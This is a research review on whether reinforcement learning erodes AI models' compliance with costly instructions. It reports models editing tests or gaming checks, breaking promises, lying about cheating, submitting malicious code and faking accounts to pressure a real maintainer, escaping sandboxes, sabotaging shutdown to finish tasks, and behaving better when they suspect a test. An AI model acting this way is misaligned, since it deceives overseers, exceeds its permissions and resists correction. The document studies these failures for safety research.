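High scores on IFEval and IFBench are weak evidence for or against the structural view's central claim, which concerns instructions that make the model less likely to succeed at its task. Suppose 2% of an operator's prompts contain such an instruction. A model that broke all of these instructions but obeyed every other one would still comply 98% of the time.

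A more relevant test gives the model a rule and a task it can complete only by breaking that rule, so the pass rate on the task is also the rate at which the model violates the rule.

### Coding tasks that a model can pass only by breaking a rule

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built a test of this kind in *ImpossibleBench*. They took 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and altered the unit tests, the small programs that check the code, to contradict the written specification. In one problem, the specification implies that a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test passes only if it returns 3. Each task has a "one-off" version, in which a single expected value is wrong, and a "conflicting" version, in which an added test contradicts an existing one.

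The prompt told the model to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 did much better on the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, passing only 2.9%. On those problems, it wrote a single short program without tools.

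Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the prompt explicitly forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as returning an object that counts as equal to any text. Returning such an object leaves the tests unchanged but violates the instruction to follow the specification, so a checker that looked only for edited test files would count it as compliance.

On the short problems, the rate of cheating depended heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems when the prompt only told them to implement the specification and not to modify the tests. The strictest prompt, which told them to stop if they found a flawed test and not to tailor the code to it, cut this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Scores on the original, solvable problems didn't change significantly. Some of the violations under the looser prompt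 may have been misunderstandings, since programmers often treat tests as part of the requirement.

The strict wording rules out that excuse, and it had much less effect on the SWE-bench tasks. It lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%, though the change for Opus 4.1 is small enough to be chance. Giving the models a way to finish without cheating helped more. In the standard set-up, a model whose submission failed got an error message and another turn. When Zhong and colleagues let the models end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's fell much less. An operator can offer this option without retraining the model, so a large part of the problem was easy to fix for the two OpenAI models.

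The results don't show that RL caused the violations, because the benchmark compares finished models that differ in many ways. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-4.1, which answers without a reasoning trace, cheated so rarely on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks that there were only 13 cases to classify. This fits the structural view, but weaker models may also cheat less because they can't find a trick that works. Anthropic's models showed the opposite pattern, with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheating less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models cheated most on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy, not hard, perhaps because they had turns left to look for a trick.

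Newer models still do this. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave five of them cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### Whose wishes o3 followed as RL went on

Researchers need checkpoints from a single training run to find out whether RL itself changes how a model resolves such conflicts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning. It tests whether the model does what its users and developers want or what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these when the grader rewards what users want.

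Their method changes the model's beliefs and watches whether its behaviour follows. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, which described a world where the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents never showed an AI model acting on these preferences, so the model couldn't simply imitate them. The measure is then:

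gap = rate of a style when the grader wants it and users don't − rate of that style when users want it and the grader doesn't

If a model writes compact one-line lists 80% of the time under one belief and 30% under the other, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Most results give the gap in log-odds instead, so that a change in a habit already near 0% or 100% can still show up. The tests set the two parties against each other because, in early trials, models told only about the grader's preference inferred that users probably shared it. A model that wanted to please users would then have looked like one that wanted to please the grader.

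They also tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

The researchers trained 36 copies of each o3 checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, which served as a control. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party it was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the late model hadn't just become more responsive to whatever it had read about anyone's preferences.

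Coding style is trivial, but they found the same pattern with honesty. In one task, a supervisor makes the model promise never to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model can complete the assignment only by using it. This is a costly instruction in the strict sense. The two checkpoints broke the promise at these rates:

| Belief about what the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
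|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed, gave a similar result. Some of the late checkpoint's traces contain explicit reasoning that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty and that the grader will run unit tests, followed by a plan to make the promise and break it.

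Whether o3 broke its promise depended more on its beliefs about reward at the late checkpoint than at the early one. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more reliably than the early one did under either belief. The table doesn't show that RL made o3 break more promises. Before training on any of the invented documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time, and the early checkpoint's rate was also well above the 40% in the table.

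### What the missing safety training means

The o3 run trained only for capabilities and included no safety training. It left out the later stages that, on the transient view, repair instruction following, and Højmark and colleagues tested no o3 checkpoint that had been through them. Their result is good evidence, from one model, for the pressure that the structural view describes, but it provides no evidence about whether that pressure persists after a full training pipeline.

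It does suggest that a convincing repair would have to shrink the gap between the two beliefs as well as lower the rate of broken promises. A lower rate alone would not be enough, because safety training that rewards honesty would make even a purely reward-seeking model honest in tests, just as the belief that the grader wanted honesty did for the late checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the gap may be hard to shrink, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns full reward, which leaves training nothing to correct. Varied training may strengthen this tendency to anticipate the grader, if the hypothesis that van der Weij and colleagues' framework is meant to test is right.

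Finished models provide some evidence. On short Python tasks, gpt-oss-120b as released leaned towards the grader by 33 points on average, while Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, leaned by only 2. The documents were about OpenAI, which may have meant little to a Chinese model, but the comparison gives no reason to think that a strong lean is inevitable. Redwood Research, a safety research group, also trained copies of both models further, using RL on coding tasks that rewarded tampering with the tests. The lean rose to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and 15 in Kimi K2.5. So more outcome training can increase reward-seeking even after a model has been through its developer's whole pipeline, as the weak structural view predicts. But the reward in this training was faulty, and protecting the test files would have removed that incentive to cheat.

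The o3 result comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was small and uncertain in agentic coding, one of the tests closest to an operator's use. There was also hardly any change on a more direct measure, in which the grader's preference was visible in the task itself. The early and late checkpoints acted on that preference in 39% to 42% of cases. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint disregarded the user's request. Højmark and colleagues trust such tests less, because a capable model may recognise the visible preference as a trap. But vigji found no increase in Olmo 3, which is another reason not to assume that every RL run has this effect.

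### Mythos 5 and the real maintainer

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

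Staying within the exercise limited the model's chance of success, because its legitimate attempts had stalled. One possible explanation for the attack is that Mythos 5 didn't know the people it targeted were real, since it referred to them as simulated "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the incident with simulated tools. During a long task, the model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The AISI team stopped the run just before the attack, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns.

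Researchers added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four of these statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model could draw the right conclusion from the evidence but didn't act on it while working on the task.

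An outright prohibition worked far better than the 16 factual statements. When the summary also contained a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% is alarming for such an instruction. The test was perhaps harsher than ordinary use, because operators normally put such rules in the system prompt, while here the prohibition sat in a summary that otherwise led up to the attack. A flat prohibition leaves less to judge than a limit such as "attack only targets in the exercise", which requires the model to decide what belongs to the exercise, a decision it can get wrong in its own favour.

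Misjudgement of this kind was common. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of guidance for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in those of any other model they compared. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made such errors more often than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability can't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Anthropic found much the same in separate incidents of its own, where Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.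 *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) likewise reports that some models resist being switched off while a task is unfinished.

One would expect these results if training had rewarded finishing tasks more strongly than respecting limits. But AISI had no access to the details of Mythos 5's training, and Järviniemi and colleagues describe their evidence about the cause as relatively indirect.

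### The trend across releases

If outcome rewards keep making models less likely to follow instructions that reduce their chance of success, violations should become more common as developers do more RL, unless developers also do more to counteract this effect. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a designated target and an unrelated third party that the model could attack instead. The table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to the third party, and the main reason in its traces when it didn't.

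| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
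| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's rate rose steeply with Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero, while OpenAI's rose with each release. Some of the low rates are less reassuring because of why the models held back. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mostly because it saw no practical way to make one, and a more capable model with the same priorities might have gone ahead.

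Anthropic's own tests show a similar improvement on more ordinary work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation in which a model does a routine task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The researchers deliberately weaken the sandbox and place something outside it that would help finish the task. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026.

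That is a twelvefold drop within months, in a model that *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as better than its predecessors at finding software vulnerabilities. If the drop reflects a real change in the model's priorities, it is the best evidence that the loss of instruction following is temporary even when obeying makes success less likely, because violations fell as ability rose. It doesn't show how much training effort the improvement required or whether it reduced performance elsewhere.

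The improvement is also narrower than the drop suggests. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehave far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures at deployment reduce how often the models reach outside by up to 96%, which would bring a rate of one third down to little more than 1%. One of these measures is describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, which suggests that the standard test leaves the boundary at least partly unstated. To that extent, the test measures the model's caution rather than its obedience. A plain instruction evidently still has a strong effect.

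### Models that suspect a test

All of these improvements could be smaller than they look. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated challenges, but later Claude models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the better behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

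By a rough calculation, a newer model would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios for suspicion alone to bring the sandbox rate down from 39% to 3.1%. This assumes that the model never breaks limits when it suspects a test and is otherwise exactly as willing to break them as Mythos 5. Such a high rate of suspicion is plausible. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a different AISI test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. To explain Opus 5's fall from 60% to 1% in the simulated challenges, suspicion would have to be present in more than 98% of runs and prevent an attack every time. Suspicion is therefore less plausible as a complete explanation for Opus 5, although a model can also act on a suspicion that it never writes down.

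Tests can also overstate how often a model would break limits in real use, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may conclude that breaking them harms nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's rising rates are therefore as hard to interpret as Anthropic's falling ones. Astra's attacks still went beyond its instructions, whatever it believed about the target.

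A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the dispute between the two views as well as the quality of the measurements. The o3 experiments suggest that RL can make compliance depend on what the model thinks is being rewarded, and such a model would behave well whenever it believed it was being graded. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for any reasoning about oversight outside the task, whether or not the model has decided that it is in a test. More runs of the same simulated challenges would not settle the question. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to Claude models from before and after the improvement would be informative, because the method changes the model's belief through fine-tuning and so gives it less to be suspicious of.

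Monitoring actual use avoids much of the problem. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 reports one group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, all aimed at completing the user's task rather than at any goal of the model's own. But most completions involve no conflict between a rule and the task. If such a conflict arises in one completion in a thousand, an overall violation rate of 0.01% would mean the model breaks the rule in one conflict out of ten. Monitors can also miss the cases that matter most. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

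## What each explanation predicts for control of more capable models

If the loss of instruction following is temporary, operators' control over more capable models will depend on how much effort developers put into training it, and control will be weakest in newly released models. If the loss is structural, control will either fail where compliance is hardest to check or require developers to accept a tradeoff again in each generation. Small failure rates matter more as models become agents, because an agent that takes hundreds of steps may have hundreds of chances to break a rule.

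### Forecasts on five questions

| Question | Transient view | Weak structural view | Strong structural view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens as more compute goes into RL? | Compliance holds if instructions stay in the training mix | Compliance drops with each extension and recovers after a new repair | Compliance drops and never fully recovers |
| What happens on longer tasks? | Violations become rarer as models practise long tasks | Training for compliance becomes more expensive | Violations become more common at each step |
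| What about instructions that no program can check? | They improve as developers find better ways to judge them | Only the kinds that developers train on improve | They fall further behind checkable ones |
| What about costly instructions? | Training on some conflicts carries over to new ones | Compliance slips in each new kind of conflict until developers train on it | The model breaks the rule when it expects no check |
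| What does repair cost? | A large cost once, then little | A similar or rising cost in each generation | No amount of training is enough |

In developers' published scores, finished reasoning models follow format rules about as well as conversational models do. This contradicts the strong structural view for format rules, but the view's predictions are still unresolved for instructions that are burdensome to follow or that no program can check.

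Researchers disagree about the effect of more RL. Yang and colleagues say that RL on one kind of skill at a time rarely lowers scores gained earlier. A co-author of *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* suspects that more RL has made newer Claude models worse at following instructions about their reasoning traces, but says another possible cause is that Anthropic may have trained on the content of older models' traces and later stopped. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, cites a study in which RL on search tasks disrupted a model's instruction following as a side effect. These claims are compatible if RL mostly erodes compliance that developers don't train for, as the transient view would predict, but that would not explain the rise in GPT-6 Astra's trace compliance.

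The transient view also predicts that violations will jump when a new ability first appears and fall over the next few releases, as they did after Claude Mythos 5. Each new ability brings new ways to break a rule, and a developer can train only against failures that somebody has anticipated or noticed. An operator who accepts this view should therefore give a new model fewer permissions than its predecessor at first, even if the new model scores better on every published test.

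For instructions that no program can check, much depends on whether the language models that developers use as judges improve faster than the trained models' ability to exploit them. Progress on one kind of instruction also may not carry over to others. OpenAI used an automated search to find prompts that made models follow instructions about their reasoning traces more often, but the improvement transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words. This is only weak support for the structural view, because OpenAI changed the prompts and not the models.

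Longer tasks could make instruction following harder to restore. Suppose an agent has an independent 99% chance of respecting a limit at each step, and the developer rewards only attempts that respect it throughout. With 200 steps, about 32% of groups of eight attempts would contain no compliant attempt and so provide no training signal. With 400 steps, the figure is 87%.

Scoring each step separately avoids this problem, but it can be expensive. *The Horizon Gap* cites a mathematics experiment that needed 800,000 human labels for individual reasoning steps. A program can score steps cheaply if it can check the rule, so the cost should rise most for rules that need human judgement.

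On the weak structural view, developers decide in each generation how much to spend on control, and competition may lead them to spend less. Customers can compare mathematics and programming scores before they choose a model, but they can't see how well it will follow their own rules until they have used it. A developer could therefore cut this spending without losing many customers at first. Competition can also push spending up, since a bank that has lost money because an agent ignored its instructions will pay more for one that follows them.

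So far, the computation needed for instruction-following RL (IF-RL) isn't clearly rising as models become more capable. Yang and colleagues dropped the learned preference score that their predecessors had used in IF-RL because later training stages restored answer quality, and dropping it saved computation.

### Why a small failure rate matters for agents

If an agent respects a limit at each step with probability p, independently of earlier steps, it respects the limit throughout n steps with probability pⁿ. This probability falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for task success.

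| Chance of respecting the limit at each step | Chance of no violation in 200 steps | Steps until a violation is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 98% | about 6,900 |

For 99% of 200-step tasks to be free of violations, the agent could break the limit only about once in 20,000 steps. IFEval scores don't measure rates this low. The arithmetic also favours the transient view in one way, because each tenfold cut in the violation rate lets an agent work about ten times as long at the same risk. If the rate per step stayed the same, violations per task would increase as agents took on longer work.

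Only steps where the agent could break the rule should count toward its chance of a violation. An agent that spends most of its time reading files has few chances to delete an email without permission. If 10 of its 200 steps offer such a chance and it follows the rule 99% of the time at each, it has about a 90% chance of finishing without a violation.

The formula is useful even when steps aren't independent. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* that if the risk at each opportunity is at least ε after any history without a violation, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula can be misleading when the risk differs between runs or falls as a run goes on. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves at every opportunity, the chance of ever breaking the rule stays below 2%.

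An average violation rate can hide large differences between runs. Suppose 1% of runs break the rule at every step and the rest never break it. The average is still one violation per hundred steps, but 99% of runs are clean, compared with 13% if violations were independent. *The Horizon Gap* reports that agents' failures tend to cluster, and calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law." When agents ran a simulated vending-machine business in one test, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered.

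One common cause of clustering is the software that shortens an agent's history. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that seven models never violated a rule while it was visible, but violated it 30% of the time after the software had summarised the conversation.

Earlier mistakes can also lead to later ones. When Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into models' earlier answers, the models made more errors afterwards. This happened even with larger models but not with thinking models, which favours reasoning. If breaking a rule likewise makes later violations more likely, the average violation rate overstates the risk in a run that has been clean so far, because many violations follow an earlier one.

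Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether the risk rises or falls as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute a human would need for the task. By February 2026, new analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced Ord that the rate falls, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. In Hamilton's model, the chance of success is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where t is the length of the task, λ sets overall reliability, and k is about 0.6 for most models. If k were 1, the rate would be constant.

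The difference is large for very short and very long tasks. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, then with a constant rate it would complete 6% of four-hour tasks and be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With k = 0.6, it would complete 20% of four-hour tasks but be 99% reliable only up to about 3 seconds. Ord warns that a different curve fits the data about equally well and gives a 99% limit 20 times as long. High reliability is therefore the hardest thing to estimate from ordinary test results, although an operator with a strict rule needs that estimate.

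*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports the opposite trend. Average accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But agents rarely recovered from their first error, and the average includes the steps after it, so it doesn't directly measure the risk of a first error. The models were also old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Ord's and Mittal's results concern task failure, and rule-breaking could follow a different pattern.

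### Rules that fade during long conversations

Some violations on long tasks look like lapses, which an operator can prevent with a reminder. In one of Shen and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long, unrelated conversation, the user asks it to resume without repeating the rule. Across 103 such scenarios, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. That rate fell to 1.0% when the user repeated the rule, so the long conversation did little harm if the model had just been reminded.

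Models may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gave models a file of formatting rules near the start of a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed "never use bullet points" 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. A possible reason is that the model's earlier replies contain the required number, while obeying a prohibition leaves nothing to copy. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout, so the decline isn't inevitable. The comma rule in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* held up better, but only over single responses.

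These results fit the transient view better than the structural one. If the model broke the approval rule because it prioritised a clean inbox over permission, repeating the rule should have helped much less. Shen and colleagues also built a guard that restates relevant rules and checks each proposed action before it takes effect. With the guard, GPT-5.5 had no failures of this kind in their tests. But the guard can block only violations it detects, so it suits deletions better than rules that need judgement.

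### The older argument that agents resist correction

Long before reasoning models existed, some researchers argued that a capable agent would resist control by default. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, held that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted," including protecting their goals from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess once it is turned off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if nobody gave it a desire to survive.

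Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) made the argument more precise in *Corrigibility*. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Suppose programmers want to replace an agent's goal with the one they intended. The agent judges the change by its current goal, and the change is bad by that standard, so the agent has a reason to resist even if it understands exactly what the programmers intended. Penalizing deception isn't enough, because the agent then has a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the penalty doesn't cover.

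Soares and colleagues study this with an agent that has a shutdown button. Suppose continued work is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down after someone presses the button is worth 7, and the programmers press it half the time. The agent can then expect 8.5. If it gives up 1 unit of value from its work to mislead the programmers, and this cuts the chance of a press to 10%, it can expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, so it does better by misleading them. If shutdown is worth 12 instead, the agent gains by provoking a shutdown. Making shutdown worth exactly 10 removes both incentives in this example, but Soares and colleagues knew of no general solution that met all their requirements.

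### Is poor instruction following evidence for this argument?

Failures on format rules are almost no evidence that a model resists correction, although Fu and colleagues call the tension between reasoning and obedience "central to the alignment problem in reasoning-centric systems." A model gains nothing by using a forbidden comma, whatever its goals. An agent that wanted to protect its goals would probably follow such rules carefully, because visible disobedience could get it retrained. Good format scores therefore don't show that a model would accept correction.

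The argument comes closer to predicting violations when the model gains something by disobeying. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several of which, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Palisade Research, which introduced the test, links this behaviour in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* to training in which models learn to get around obstacles.

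A desire to finish the task seems to explain most of the resistance to shutdown. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, analysed Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model resisted in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the prompt stated clearly that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with a strong desire for self-preservation.

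A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* objected that the instructions weren't really ambiguous. In this view, the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help it reach many goals, but doesn't find that reason strong enough to override an explicit order. If so, researchers should measure how the strength of this reasoning changes with more RL on long tasks. Another commenter, writing about Palisade's experiments, expects no sharp boundary between resisting shutdown to finish one task and resisting it in general.

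The structural view and the corrigibility argument are therefore separate claims, though both predict failures on instructions that interfere with finishing a task. Outcome rewards could teach a model a habit of finishing tasks without giving it a lasting goal to protect, and a model with such a goal could still follow every format rule. The structural problem would become a corrigibility problem if RL turned the habit into a goal that persists between tasks. The clearest sign would be a model that resists correction despite explicit instructions and with no task left to finish, which the experiments above don't show.

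### Can developers train models to value instructions?

The best reply to the corrigibility argument is that more capable models also understand instructions better, and that developers can train them to value following them. Such training addresses the problem because, if a model's goal is to do what its operator currently asks, an instruction to stop doesn't conflict with that goal. Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" allows for this kind of training. Better understanding alone isn't enough, since the agent Soares and colleagues describe knows what its programmers want and resists anyway.

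Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to a clearer instruction and thinking models' better performance on requests that go against trained habits are both modest evidence for this reply. But training may instead produce a model that aims for a good grade, as the experiments on o3 suggest. Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties applies here too, because adding penalties to a model that mainly pursues reward restrains it without changing its goal.

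### What an operator could measure at each release

An operator could keep a private set of its own rules and tasks and run it on every new release, with the same surrounding software each time. Developers can't train on a set they have never seen. Five measurements would help to show which forecast is coming true:

1. **Violations per opportunity.** The operator should count only the steps at which the model could have broken the rule, and test again after the next update. A jump at release followed by a fall is the pattern that the transient view predicts. Zero violations in n independent runs still allows a true rate of about 3/n, so showing that 99% of runs are clean takes about 300 clean runs.
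2. **Neutral and costly versions of the same rule.** In the costly version, the rule could block the quickest route to a result. If the difference in compliance between the two shrinks with each release and stays small in new kinds of conflict, that favours the transient view.
3. **Length and reminders.** The same rule should appear early in short and long tasks, with and without a reminder, and the operator should score prohibitions separately from requirements. Violations that a reminder prevents are probably lapses. The position of the rule matters too, since the models in the shutdown trials obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where operators usually put their rules.
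4. **Rules that need judgement.** People should score a sample of responses for rules such as "don't give advice that a cautious lawyer would object to." If compliance with these rules falls further behind compliance with checkable ones, that supports the strong structural view.
5. **The cost of control.** The operator can compare task success with and without the rules, then add what it spends on reminders, automatic checks and human review. On the transient view, this cost should fall from one release to the next. A cost that stays high while compliance holds steady fits the weak structural view, though an operator can't see what the developer spent on training.

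Mittal similarly advises companies to measure reliability at each step on their own tasks, because an agent that looks dependable in a short test can fail soon afterwards.

The operator should also compare its test results with logs of real work, matched for how often rules and tasks conflict. If the model breaks rules more often in real work, it may be behaving better in tests because it detects signs of testing. A falling violation rate in the private set would then not justify giving it more freedom.
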